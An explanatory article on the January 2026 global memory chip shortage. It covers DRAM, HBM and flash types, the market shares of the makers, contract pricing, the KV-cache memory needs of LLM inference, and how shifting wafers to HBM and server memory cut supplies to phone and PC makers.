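# The memory chip shortage of January 2026: how AI data centers raised the price of phones, PCs and other devices

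## What are the kinds of memory, who makes them and how are they priced?

In January 2026 memory chips were in short supply worldwide because companies building data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) were buying so many. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and other American technology firms had absorbed much of the supply, according to Reuters' *Surging memory chip prices dim outlook for consumer electronics makers* (2026), and chipmakers were putting those higher-margin orders ahead of parts for consumer devices. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, the three largest memory makers, all said they were struggling to keep up with demand. HP's chief executive, Enrique Lores, had said in November 2025 that the company would raise its PC prices, and Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small, cheap computers, had announced increases in December. On January 22 Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, said rising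 memory prices could limit the company's revenue from PC chips that year. Storage was also running short. Seagate, one of the three remaining hard drive makers, said in January that it had no high-capacity data center drives left to sell for 2026, according to 中新经纬's *存储硬盘三巨头之一，宣布大举扩产* (2026).

### What each kind of memory does

The word "memory" covers several products, and a shortage of one does not automatically mean a shortage of the others.

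DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is working memory, listed as "RAM" in the specifications of a phone or laptop. It holds whatever the processor is using at the moment, such as open apps and browser tabs. Each cell stores one bit, a 1 or a 0, as a tiny electric charge. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to refresh every cell many times a second, and the data are lost when the power goes off. But DRAM is fast, and the processor can fetch data from it in about a ten-millionth of a second.

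Most DRAM belongs to one of a few families. DDR goes into PCs and servers, usually on a small circuit board (a module) that plugs into the main board. DDR5 is the current generation. DDR4, the previous generation, is still used in older PCs and in a lot of equipment that is not redesigned every year, such as routers and industrial machines. The two do not fit the same sockets, so a manufacturer with a DDR4 product cannot simply switch to DDR5 when DDR4 runs short. LPDDR is a low-power version for phones, tablets and thin laptops. Graphics memory, or GDDR, sits around the processor of a graphics card or game console and moves data faster than DDR.

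High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is also DRAM, but the maker stacks eight, twelve or more chips and links them with thousands of vertical connections through the silicon. The stack sits beside an AI processor in the same package. The short distance and very wide connection let data move many times faster than between a processor and an ordinary module. HBM also uses more silicon per bit. Market researchers therefore often report it separately and call all other DRAM (DDR, LPDDR and graphics memory) conventional DRAM.

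NAND flash stores data for the long term. Its cells trap charge behind an insulating layer, which holds it for years without power. Many flash chips store three bits in each cell, and some store four, which lowers the cost per bit but slows the chip down. Reading from flash takes hundreds of times as long as reading from DRAM, so flash cannot replace DRAM as working memory. The "256 GB" on a phone's box is the amount of flash. A solid-state drive (SSD) is a set of flash chips with a controller, and an enterprise SSD is one built for data centers.

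Hard drives store data magnetically on spinning platters. Before reading data, an arm has to move to the right track, which takes several thousandths of a second. But hard drives are cheaper. In October 2026, SSDs cost about 20 times as much, according to a figure relayed by 中新经纬, though flash had become much more expensive by then. Data center operators therefore use both. *AI Data Center Demand Revives HDD* (2026), by the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, describes the usual split, with "cold" data such as backups and old records on hard drives and frequently used data on SSDs. The trade calls the large data center hard drives "nearline" drives.

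At the start of 2026, a mid-priced phone typically had about 8 gigabytes of DRAM and 128 or 256 gigabytes of flash. A typical laptop had 16 gigabytes of DRAM and a 512-gigabyte SSD. An ordinary data center server might have several hundred gigabytes of DRAM, and AI servers have far more. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026) that the research firm Counterpoint counted 1.5 terabytes of DRAM for each central processor in Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack, a cabinet full of linked AI processors, nearly three times the figure for the previous generation. That is as much DRAM as in about 94 typical laptops.

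### From wafers to bits

DRAM and flash both start as a wafer, a polished disc of silicon, generally 300 millimetres across. In a chip factory, or fab, machines build the circuits on the wafer layer by layer, in hundreds of steps that take months. The same rectangular pattern repeats across the disc. A saw cuts the disc into separate chips, testing equipment identifies the faulty ones, and the maker packages the rest and mounts them on modules or drives.

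A common DRAM chip holds 16 gigabits, or 2 gigabytes (a byte is eight bits). If each chip measures 70 square millimetres, a wafer has room for roughly 900 of them. If they all worked, the wafer would provide about 1.8 terabytes of memory, enough for some 110 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. In practice some chips fail. The share that works is called the yield, and it is one of the things that separate good memory makers from poor ones.

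The industry measures the size of a fab in wafers per month, but analysts measure memory supply in bits because the number of bits per wafer varies. A maker gets more bits from each wafer when it moves to smaller cells, and fewer when it switches production to HBM.

They also measure the number of bits shipped separately from revenue. *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* (Choi, 2026) gives Counterpoint's figures for flash in the third quarter, when makers shipped 6% more bits than in the quarter before and earned about 16% more for each bit. Together, these increases produced the 23% rise in revenue (1.06 × 1.16 ≈ 1.23), so most of the rise came from higher prices rather than more flash. SK Hynix shipped roughly the same number of bits as before, but its average price rose by more than 20% because it sold more of them as enterprise SSDs.

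### The makers

Very few companies make memory chips. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* and *Global NAND Market Share by Revenue, Q2 2025* (2026) estimate their shares of worldwide revenue for the two quarters on either side of New Year 2026.

| Maker | DRAM, Q4 2025 | DRAM, Q1 2026 | Flash, Q4 2025 | Flash, Q1 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung (South Korea) | 36% | 38% | 27% | 29% |
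| SK Hynix (South Korea) | 32% | 29% | 22% | 18% |
| Micron (United States) | 22% | 22% | 12% | 13% |
| CXMT (China) | 8% | 8% | – | – |
| Nanya (Taiwan) | 2% | 2% | – | – |
| Kioxia (Japan) | – | – | 15% | 14% |
| Sandisk (United States) | – | – | 12% | 13% |
| YMTC (China) | – | – | 12% | 14% |

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron took about 90% of the world's DRAM revenue when the shortage made headlines, and they also make nearly all HBM. SK Hynix led in DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2025 with 39%, Samsung and SK Hynix were level in the third, and Samsung regained the lead in the fourth. The three companies' combined share changed little during the shortage. Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) reported TrendForce's figures for the third quarter of 2026, which put Samsung at 37.8%, SK Hynix at 28.7% and Micron at 20.6%, a total of 87%.

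The main newcomer is CXMT, whose share of DRAM revenue rose from 5% to 9% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the South Korean reporter 박 (2026, *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*). Three small Taiwanese suppliers, Nanya, Winbond and PSMC, matter more to buyers of older kinds of DRAM than their size suggests. They concentrate on products from mature production lines and, as Evertiq explained, fill the gaps the big three leave as they move to newer technology.

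Flash has six sizeable makers, including the three DRAM leaders. Kioxia was once Toshiba's memory business, and Sandisk was part of the hard drive maker Western Digital until 2025. The ranking of flash makers depends on whether one counts bits or revenue. Choi gave Samsung 24% of the bits but 28% of the revenue in the third quarter of 2026. YMTC had 16% of the bits but only 13% of the revenue, because it sold cheaper products and few of them went into servers. *D램 이어 낸드도 AI 특수…내년 생산량 절반 선점* (박, 2026) reported TrendForce's ranking for the same quarter, which lists five companies and leaves out YMTC. Samsung's $28 billion and 27.9% share in that ranking imply a market of about $100 billion. The five companies together earned $86 billion, so about 14% of revenue went to suppliers outside the list.

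Only three hard drive makers remain (Seagate, Toshiba and Western Digital) out of more than 220 companies that have made the drives since 1956, by Tom's Hardware's count. In July 2026 TrendForce relayed a report that gave Western Digital and Seagate more than 40% of the market each and Toshiba around 17%. The report that 中新经纬 passed on in October put Toshiba at just over 10%, but it measured share by storage capacity. The July figure probably counts drives, judging by older data in StorageNewsletter's *Total HDD Units Rise to 32 Million in 3Q24*. In the third quarter of 2024, Toshiba shipped 18.6% of the world's hard drives but only 11.5% of their total capacity (39 of 340 exabytes, each a million terabytes). Its average drive held 6.6 terabytes, against 12.4 for Western Digital. The lower figure is more useful for data centers because they buy capacity.

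### How buyers pay for memory

Large buyers, such as phone makers, PC makers and the hyperscalers that run the biggest data centers, negotiate a contract price with the memory maker, usually monthly or quarterly. Smaller firms mostly buy from distributors and traders at the spot price, which is the price for immediate delivery and can change daily. The spot market is much smaller than the contract market, but it reacts sooner to news of a shortage and its prices swing further. William Kerwin, an analyst at Morningstar, told Reuters that Apple was better placed than other companies partly because it bought on contract and avoided "more volatile spot pricing", though he did not think it immune.

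A long-term agreement reserves memory for a year or more but does not necessarily fix the price. Some agreements cap it, and by late 2026 such caps covered nearly half of the volume customers were buying, according to the TrendForce figures in Evertiq. A buyer can also need more than it reserved. North American cloud companies ordered extra server modules after signing their agreements, which was the main reason DRAM contract prices rose in the third quarter. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* predicted that long-term agreements would make large buyers less dependent on the spot market and might calm DRAM's notorious price swings.

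Widely different figures for memory price rises can both be right because they cover different products. In January 2026 Reuters reported Counterpoint's estimate that memory prices across the market had risen 50% in the previous year. In the same article Tobey Gonnerman, the president of the chip distributor Fusion Worldwide, said some products had risen 1,000% over two quarters, which made them eleven times as expensive. He was describing the worst cases, and his company deals with buyers who cannot get what they need elsewhere.

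Most price reports compare a quarter with the previous one, a measure called "quarter on quarter" or QoQ. TrendForce projected that conventional DRAM contract prices would rise 90–95% QoQ in the first quarter of 2026, to 1.90 to 1.95 times their level in October to December. This is not an annualized rate. "Year on year" compares a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, which gives a much larger figure when prices have been rising for a long time. Figures also vary with the products they include. TrendForce's projection for conventional DRAM and HBM together was lower, at 80–85%.

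Successive price rises compound. Counterpoint expected memory prices to rise another 40% to 50% in the first quarter of 2026, after a 50% rise the year before. At the upper end, memory that once cost $100 would cost $150 after the first rise and $225 after the second, rather than the $200 that adding the percentages would suggest. A further rise of only 15% would add another $34, about a third of the original price. At the start of December 2026, TrendForce was forecasting a 10–15% rise in conventional DRAM contract prices for the fourth quarter, which it correctly described as a slowdown, although buyers would still pay more than they had in the summer.

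## Why do AI data centers need so much memory?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, keeps two large sets of numbers in fast memory while it answers a question. The weights are the numbers it learned during training, and the key-value cache is a working record of the conversation so far. *FlashAccel* (2026), a paper on adding fast flash memory to AI processors, describes how everyone using the same copy of a model shares its weights, while each conversation needs its own cache. Memory use therefore rises with the size of the model, the number of users and the length of their conversations.

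### What a model keeps in memory

The model splits the user's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about three quarters of a word in English. It then processes the whole prompt at once in a phase called prefill. In each layer, it calculates a "key" and a "value" for every token. The model uses the keys to determine how much each earlier token matters to a later one, and the values contain the information it takes from the earlier tokens.

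In the next stage, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the keys and values of all the tokens before it. Recalculating these at every step would be very slow, so the system stores them in the key-value cache, which grows with every token of the prompt and the answer.

*RAPID-Serve* (2026), a paper on running prefill and decode on the same processor, gives a formula for the size of the cache. For one token it comes to:

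cache bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

The 2 is there because the model stores both a key and a value. Each layer has several "heads" that process the earlier text at the same time, each in a different way. The head size is how many numbers each key or value contains.

For example, a model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per number needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 megabytes, for each token. A short chat of 1,000 tokens needs a third of a gigabyte, but a conversation of 131,072 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, needs about 43 gigabytes, nearly three times the DRAM in a typical laptop. Conversations get this long when people give the model long documents or a lot of computer code. If the model has 70 billion weights of 2 bytes each, the weights take up 140 gigabytes, which is less than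 four conversations of that length would need.

Small models can have large caches too. *PackKV* (2025), a paper on compressing the cache, describes a CodeLlama model whose 7 billion weights take up 14 gigabytes. A 100,000-token conversation adds 50 gigabytes of cache. The model is a tenth of the size of the one in the example above, but it uses more cache per token because it stores separate keys and values for each of its 32 heads. Many newer models share keys and values between heads to save memory.

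### Why reading is slower than calculating

During prefill, the processor handles many tokens together and can use each weight many times after fetching it from memory, so the speed of calculation is usually the limit. During decode, the processor has to read the weights and the whole cache to produce a single token, and it does very little arithmetic with each number it reads. Its arithmetic units sit idle while they wait for data, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). *LLaMCAT* (2025) notes that the processor may use less than 1% of its calculating power during decode.

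The size of the gap is easy to estimate for Nvidia's Rubin GPU (a GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that does most AI calculations). The specifications published by Wccftech give each GPU 288 gigabytes of HBM, which it can read at 22 terabytes a second. It can do about 4 quadrillion calculations a second with 2-byte numbers. For the 70-billion-weight model above:

- Reading all 140 gigabytes of weights takes 6.4 milliseconds.
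- Multiplying and adding once for each weight takes about 0.035 milliseconds.
- Reading the cache of one 131,072-token conversation takes another 2 milliseconds.

The GPU could therefore write at most about 120 tokens a second for this user, and faster arithmetic would hardly help. A typical laptop, by contrast, reads its DRAM at only about 0.1 terabytes a second, and at that speed reading the weights alone would take 1.4 seconds per token. This is why AI processors need HBM, even though it costs far more than conventional DRAM and uses about three times as much wafer capacity per bit.

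Data center operators answer many users together, which is called batching, so that the GPU can read the weights once and use them for every conversation in the batch. But the GPU must still read a separate cache for each conversation. The example model spends more time reading caches than weights once a single user's conversation passes about 427,000 tokens, or once 32 users' conversations pass about 13,400 tokens each. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) works out this crossover for the general case and concludes that reading the cache is almost always the limit for services with many long conversations.

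Batching also takes a lot of memory, so an operator needs more of it to serve more people with the same processors. The caches for 32 conversations of 131,072 tokens each would fill 1.4 terabytes, nearly all the memory of five Rubin GPUs, before counting the model's weights.

### The systems shown in January 2026

In January 2026, Nvidia and AMD presented new AI systems at CES, the consumer electronics show in Las Vegas. Each system is a rack of 72 linked GPUs. Engadget's *CES 2026 proved the PC industry is hosed this year* (2026) directly connected these systems to the PC memory shortage.

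| | Nvidia Vera Rubin | AMD Helios |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 72 | 72 |
| HBM per GPU | 288 GB | 432 GB |
| HBM per rack | 20.7 TB | 31 TB |
| Same amount of memory in 16 GB laptops | about 1,290 | about 1,940 |

AMD's Helios rack has 50% more HBM than Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack. At CES, AMD said Helios could read that memory at a combined 1.4 petabytes (1,400 terabytes) a second, Tom's Hardware reported. AMD had raised the figure to 1.7 petabytes by launch, according to ServeTheHome, which called memory speed one of the main bottlenecks in running AI models. Nvidia's rack reaches about 1.6 petabytes a second.

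A Vera Rubin rack has more LPDDR than HBM. Its 36 central processors (CPUs), which prepare data and direct the work of the GPUs, can have up to 54 terabytes of LPDDR between them. That brings the rack's total memory to as much as 74.7 terabytes, the same as about 4,670 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. The LPDDR alone would be enough for 6,750 phones with 8 gigabytes each, so AI data centers were competing with phone makers for the same kind of chip, as well as for space in the factories that make memory.

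The amount of memory in each rack had grown quickly. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reported Nvidia's claim that a Vera Rubin rack has 50% more HBM and 2.5 times as much CPU memory as a rack of the previous generation, Blackwell. For a data center with 40,000 Rubin GPUs, Nvidia lists 12 petabytes of HBM and up to 30 petabytes of LPDDR. Together, that is up to as much memory as in 2.6 million laptops.

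The LPDDR figures are maximums, and customers can order less. TrendForce (2026) suggested in August that high prices might lead cloud companies to order less LPDDR or to choose future AI chips with less HBM. Otherwise, they would have to raise their budgets again to get the number of chips they had planned. How much memory data centers need depends partly on its price, because a rack with less memory still works, although it can handle fewer long conversations at once.

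### Why AI also needs ordinary servers

Cloud companies were buying large amounts of ordinary server memory as well as HBM and LPDDR, which may have made it harder for PC makers to buy DDR5. TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026) attributed this demand to a shift from training AI models toward inference, which means running them for customers. Inference needs general-purpose servers, while training mostly uses GPUs. In the last quarter of 2025, cloud companies aggressively ordered extra server modules in many sizes, and conventional DRAM prices rose sharply.

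These servers do the work around the model, such as receiving the user's request, checking the account, searching for documents and saving the results. Memory outside the GPU can also hold caches. When a user stops typing for ten minutes, the operator can move the conversation's cache from HBM to cheaper DRAM and bring it back later, which avoids processing the whole conversation again. Some of this data also goes to flash storage.

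AI agents add to both kinds of demand. In an agent, a model carries out a task in many steps, for example by searching the web, writing a program, running it and correcting the errors. The model runs on GPUs, but the web browser and the program run on ordinary CPUs with their own DRAM. Each step also adds text to the conversation, which makes the cache larger. TrendForce (2026) said in May that agents were greatly increasing businesses' use of AI, with heavy users consuming up to four times as many tokens as before.

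AI agents probably contributed more to memory demand later in 2026 than to the shortage in January. In March, Micron named agents as one reason for strong demand for traditional servers in its *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026). In April, TechInsights said in *System Memory is No Longer an Afterthought in AI Server Design* (2026) that agents, longer conversations and thousands of simultaneous users had made DDR memory a primary constraint for designers of AI servers.

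### How much memory did data centers take?

In October 2025 the largest buyers, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, asked Micron for open-ended orders and said they would take as much as it could deliver at any price, according to two people briefed on the talks who spoke to Reuters for *The AI frenzy is driving a new global supply chain crisis*. In January, Mims (2026), in *The Global Memory-Chip Shortage Will Cost Us All*, mentioned a plan by Elon Musk's company xAI to invest more than $20 billion in one data center complex in Mississippi.

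Spending was still very high in the autumn. Microsoft reported capital spending of $45.2 billion for a single quarter, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung*. About 75% of that, or $34 billion, went on short-lived equipment such as GPUs and CPUs. Higher memory and storage prices accounted for part of the spending, so the total is a poor guide to how many chips Microsoft received.

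Shares of output are more informative, but the published estimates measure different things. In the best-known one, TrendForce estimated that data centers would take more than 70% of the high-end memory chips made in 2026. Mims, who reported the estimate in the Wall Street Journal, said that it covered data centers "both conventional and for AI", so it includes servers for email, online shops and company databases. It also covers only the chips that TrendForce classes as high-end, and Mims does not say which those are. For both reasons, the figure is not AI's share of the world's memory.

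In March 2026 Micron estimated that data centers would, for the first time, account for more than 50% of demand for DRAM and flash in 2026. The estimate covers all grades of memory and counts it in bits, so it is a better guide to data centers' share of the whole market. But it too includes ordinary data centers as well as AI ones, and it measures demand, which in a shortage is more than buyers receive.

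In December 2025, TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025) relayed a much lower estimate from the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times. The newspaper estimated that cloud companies would need about 3 exabytes of high-speed memory in 2026, which is 7.5% of the bits in its figure for world DRAM capacity, 40 exabytes. It raised the share to nearly 20% to allow for the extra wafer capacity that HBM and fast graphics memory need.

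| Estimate for 2026 | Share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, in Mims | over 70% | high-end memory going to all data centers |
| Micron | over 50% | bits of DRAM and flash wanted by all data centers |
| Commercial Times, in TrendForce | nearly 20% | DRAM capacity needed for AI's high-speed memory |

The Commercial Times figure is the only one of these meant to measure AI alone, and it is rough. It doubles the estimated needs of Google, Amazon and OpenAI to allow for spare capacity, and it includes saved copies of models in training, which companies normally keep on drives rather than in DRAM. It also leaves out most of the ordinary server memory that AI services use, and including that memory would raise the share. AI's share of DRAM production in 2026 was probably between 20% and 50%, but none of these estimates can narrow the range further.

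### Did OpenAI buy 40% of the world's DRAM?

One especially widespread claim about the shortage was that OpenAI had bought 40% of the world's DRAM for Stargate, its program of giant data centers. The claim stems from preliminary agreements that OpenAI signed with Samsung and SK Group, the parent of SK Hynix, in Seoul on October 1, 2025. According to OpenAI (2025), the two chipmakers planned to increase production of advanced memory, "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month". A wafer start is a wafer that enters production. The announcement included no price, delivery dates or quantity that OpenAI had to buy.

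Reuters reported that Stargate would need up to 900,000 wafers a month by 2029. Kotaku put that at roughly 40% of global DRAM output, which implies that the world was making about 2.25 million wafers a month. This compares future demand with current production, so the share will be smaller if the industry builds more factories by 2029. SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, said the planned supply was about double the world's monthly production of HBM at the time.

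The documents were letters of intent, which state what the parties hope to agree on later. Kotaku pointed out that they were not legally binding and that OpenAI had not bought the DRAM. More than a year after the signing, *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* (Jie, 2026) described the 900,000 wafers as a production target, not a binding order. Such letters do not always lead to a contract. Nvidia and OpenAI signed one in September 2025 for what they called a landmark partnership and later abandoned the idea, according to *Why Investors Shouldn't Panic About Nvidia's Commitments* (Peers).

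Some orders did follow. In March 2026 a South Korean newspaper reported that Samsung would supply OpenAI with up to 800 million gigabits of HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, in the second half of the year, according to Reuters (Yang, 2026). The memory was for OpenAI's first AI processor, which it was developing with the chip designer Broadcom. SamMobile (2026) put the order at about 7% of Samsung's HBM output for the year, less than the amounts set aside for Nvidia and AMD.

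The order of 100,000 terabytes would take far fewer than 900,000 wafers a month. If a wafer of conventional DRAM provides about 1.8 terabytes and a wafer of HBM a third of that, Samsung would need roughly 170,000 wafers over six months, or 28,000 a month. That is about 3% of the 2025 target, or 6% if half the chips on each wafer were faulty.

Later announcements did not close the gap. AFP's *Samsung and SK hynix to supply AI memory chips* (2026) reported that a South Korean presidential adviser announced memory and chip agreements worth $950 billion with American companies in July 2026. The article named Nvidia and Broadcom as customers, but not OpenAI. Some of Broadcom's memory could still end up in OpenAI's processors, since Broadcom helps develop them. In September, TrendForce's *OpenAI Says It Is Working with Samsung on Next-Gen Chips* (2026) said that Samsung was reportedly supplying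 the HBM4 for the first of these processors, by then called Jalapeño. It described the 900,000 wafers as Samsung's estimate of what OpenAI might eventually need.

The letters of intent therefore cannot have taken 40% of the world's DRAM off the market in January 2026. OpenAI was using a great deal of memory by then, but much of it was in servers that cloud companies such as Microsoft had bought. The announcement may still have convinced other buyers that supplies would run short. The four American technology companies asked Micron for open-ended orders in the same month, though Reuters did not report that the OpenAI deal was the reason.

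OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, returned to South Korea at the end of October 2026. He met about 50 Samsung executives, including the head of the company's chip business, and then met Chey. TechRadar reported that neither Samsung nor OpenAI announced a new memory deal after their meeting.

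## How does making memory for AI chips reduce the supply of ordinary memory?

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make HBM in the same factories as conventional DRAM, but a wafer of HBM provides only about a third as many bits as a wafer of conventional DRAM. When the companies moved wafers to HBM, phone and PC makers therefore lost more memory than AI companies gained. The companies also used more of their production lines for conventional server memory, which left less for phones and PCs.

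### How makers build HBM

An HBM chip stores data in the same kind of cells as any other DRAM chip, but it is wired to the chips above and below it. To make these connections, the maker etches thousands of narrow holes into the wafer, fills them with metal and grinds away the back of the wafer until the metal is exposed. Some of these chips end up only 0.03 millimetres thick, less than half the width of a typical human hair. The maker then stacks up to sixteen of them on a base chip, which passes data between the stack and the processor. The metal-filled holes, called through-silicon vias, line up to form vertical wires through the stack.

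Another piece of silicon, with very fine wiring, usually links the stack to the AI processor. Each stack of HBM4 has 2,048 data lines, twice as many as the previous generation, HBM3E, and compared with 64 in an ordinary PC module. Nvidia's Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM in eight stacks of twelve chips, or 96 memory chips in total.

Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2023) put an HBM3E chip at roughly twice the size of a DDR5 chip that holds the same amount of data, because the vias and the circuits for its many data lines take up space. The base chip adds more silicon. Stacking also lowers the yield, because one bad chip or connection can ruin a whole stack.

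If each chip in a stack of twelve has a 97% chance of surviving the stacking, all twelve survive in only 0.97¹² ≈ 69% of stacks. The chips are twice as large as DDR5 chips, so a wafer starts with half as many bits and ends up with 0.5 × 0.69, or about 35%, of the bits on a DDR5 wafer. With sixteen chips in each stack, the figure falls to 31%. The 97% is only an illustration, but small losses at each step can raise the wafer area needed per bit from twice that of DDR5 to about three times.

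### Three bits lost for every bit gained

At the end of 2023, Micron said that HBM used "more than two times" as much wafer as DDR5. Three months later, Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2024) raised the figure to about three times, for HBM3E and DDR5 made with the same generation of manufacturing process. On that call, almost two years before the shortage made headlines, Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, told analysts that the ratio was common across the industry and that HBM was putting "tremendous pressure" on the supply of other memory, according to the transcript published by Insider Monkey.

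In January 2026 Micron's chief business officer, Sumit Sadana, told Mims that for each extra bit of HBM, "we lose three bits of supply of conventional DRAM". The world's total supply of memory therefore shrinks by two bits.

The arithmetic is the same for a whole factory. Imagine one that makes 100 wafers of conventional DRAM a month, and count the bits on each as one unit. If the maker moves 20 wafers to HBM, it still gets 80 units of conventional DRAM from the rest. The 20 HBM wafers provide only 6.7 units, for a total of 86.7. Conventional supply has fallen by 20% and total supply by about 13%. For any share of wafers *h*:

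- conventional supply falls by *h*
- HBM supply rises by *h* / 3
- total supply falls by *h* − *h* / 3 = 2*h* / 3

The ratio is probably higher for HBM4, but Micron has not given an exact figure. In March 2024, it predicted that HBM4 would need more wafers per bit than HBM3E. On the company's December 2025 call, transcribed in MarketBeat's *Micron Technology Q1 2026 Earnings Report* (2025), Mehrotra repeated the three-to-one ratio and said it would rise with each generation. Otto's *Micron* (2026) reports that Manish Bhatia, Micron's operations chief, put the ratio at more than three in May 2026, two months after the company began shipping HBM4 for Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. The Commercial Times estimate relayed by TrendForce (2025) was based on a ratio of four for HBM and on GDDR7, the latest graphics memory, taking 1.7 times as much capacity as standard DRAM.

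When a customer orders a fixed amount of HBM, the ratio determines how much ordinary memory production is lost. A Vera Rubin rack contains enough HBM to match the memory in about 1,290 laptops. If HBM takes three times as many wafers as ordinary memory for the same capacity, making it uses wafers that could have supplied about 3,900 laptops. At four times as many, the figure is about 5,200.

### How many wafers went to HBM?

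An outside estimate gives a ratio similar to Micron's. This check is useful because investors expect higher prices when memory is scarce, which gave Micron a reason to stress how much capacity HBM needs. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimated how much of the three largest makers' DRAM production went to HBM, in wafers and in bits. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

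| End of year | HBM's share of wafers | HBM's share of bits | Wafers per bit, compared with conventional DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 8% | 2.5 times |
| 2026 (forecast) | 22% | 9% | 2.9 times |
| 2027 (forecast) | 30% | 13% | 2.9 times |

At the end of 2025, HBM took up 18% of the wafers and provided 8% of the bits, while conventional DRAM provided 92% of the bits from 82% of the wafers. A wafer of conventional DRAM therefore provided about 2.5 times as many bits as a wafer of HBM. This ratio is lower than Micron's, perhaps because conventional DRAM includes older products with fewer bits per wafer, while Micron compared chips made with the same process. Rounding also affects the ratio, which for 2026 would be 3.0 if HBM's share of bits were 8.5% rather than 9%.

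By these estimates, the three companies could have made about 22% more conventional DRAM at the end of 2025 if they had used all their HBM wafers for it (18 ÷ 82). By the end of 2026, the figure would be 28%.

But most of this shift had already happened by January 2026. TrendForce expected HBM's share of wafers to rise by only four percentage points during the year, which would take about 5% of the wafers used for conventional DRAM. Denser chips could more than make up for this loss. In December 2025 Micron expected the industry to ship around 20% more bits of DRAM in 2026, and Counterpoint forecast a 24% increase in production, according to GamesBeat's *Memory chip prices soared up to 50% in Q4*. Combined with TrendForce's shares, these forecasts imply that conventional DRAM supply would grow by 19% to 23%.

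Makers of phones and PCs thus faced a shortage in a year when the supply of conventional DRAM was expected to grow. The shortage arose partly because data centers were buying so much conventional DRAM too.

### The lines that moved to server memory

DDR5, LPDDR and graphics memory use the same basic cell and differ mainly in the surrounding circuits, which receive commands and send data, so a factory can make them with largely the same machines. To change products, it swaps the masks, which carry the patterns projected onto the wafer, and adjusts some of the steps. Customers also have to test the new chips before they buy them in quantity. A wafer already in production cannot easily switch to another type of memory, so a decision to make more server memory affects what the factory can deliver months later.

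Switching from PC memory to server memory can be even simpler, because both can use the same DDR5 chips. The maker then only has to decide which customer gets them. A 64-gigabyte server module needs as much memory as four 16-gigabyte laptops, plus a few extra chips for correcting errors.

TrendForce's *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications, Driving Across-the-Board Price Increases in 1Q26* (2026), published on January 5, reported that chipmakers were using their most advanced processes and new capacity for server memory and HBM. They had cut supplies to both PC makers and the companies that assemble memory modules, so some PC makers had to buy from the module companies at higher prices. The chipmakers had almost run out of stock, so they could ship more only by making more.

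Graphics memory is the clearest example of products competing for the same production lines. Demand for it had weakened after Nvidia lowered its sales targets for a series of graphics cards and some PC makers cut their shipments. Its price still kept rising because graphics memory is made with a process similar to DDR5's, and DDR5 was taking up the capacity.

Micron's results for September to November 2025 are consistent with the same shift. It shipped only slightly more bits of DRAM than in the previous quarter. Its cloud memory business, which includes HBM, shipped more bits, as did its other data center business, where revenue rose 51%. Its phone and PC business shipped fewer bits but earned 13% more because prices had risen. These businesses also sell flash, so the figures do not show exactly how much DRAM moved from one group of customers to another.

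Another hypothetical factory makes 100 wafers of conventional DRAM a month, 60 for phones, PCs and other devices and 40 for servers. If the maker moves 10 of the device wafers to HBM and another 10 to server DDR5, the two shifts together leave 40 for devices.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for devices | 60 | 40 | −33% |
| Memory for data centers | 40 | 53.3 | +33% |
| Total | 100 | 93.3 | −7% |

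Total memory supply falls by only 7%, entirely because of HBM, but device makers lose a third of their memory. They lose the same amount whether a wafer goes to HBM or to server DDR5.

Counterpoint warned that supplies of LPDDR4, an older type of memory still used in many cheaper phones, were also disappearing as Samsung, SK Hynix and even China's CXMT moved production to more profitable server DDR5. Older memory is often made on older production lines, which the maker has to convert by replacing some machines and reusing others. Newer processes fit more bits on each wafer but need more steps, so the same equipment can handle fewer wafers. Partly for this reason, Micron expected to end its 2024 financial year with over 10% less wafer capacity than at its 2022 peak.

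The shortage of older DRAM was still raising smaller suppliers' sales late in 2026. Taiwan's Nanya increased its DRAM revenue by 60% in the third quarter, according to TrendForce figures reported in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026). *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* (TrendForce, 2026) found that chipmakers were still prioritizing servers over PCs and phones, and that buyers were switching to smaller modules to save money.

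### Why server memory became more profitable than HBM

If a wafer yields a third as many bits of HBM as of DDR5, each bit of HBM must sell for three times as much for the wafer to earn the same. HBM3E used to cost four to five times as much as server DDR5, according to TrendForce research reported in I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*. A wafer of HBM therefore earned roughly 1.3 to 1.7 times as much as a wafer of DDR5, before counting the cost of stacking the chips.

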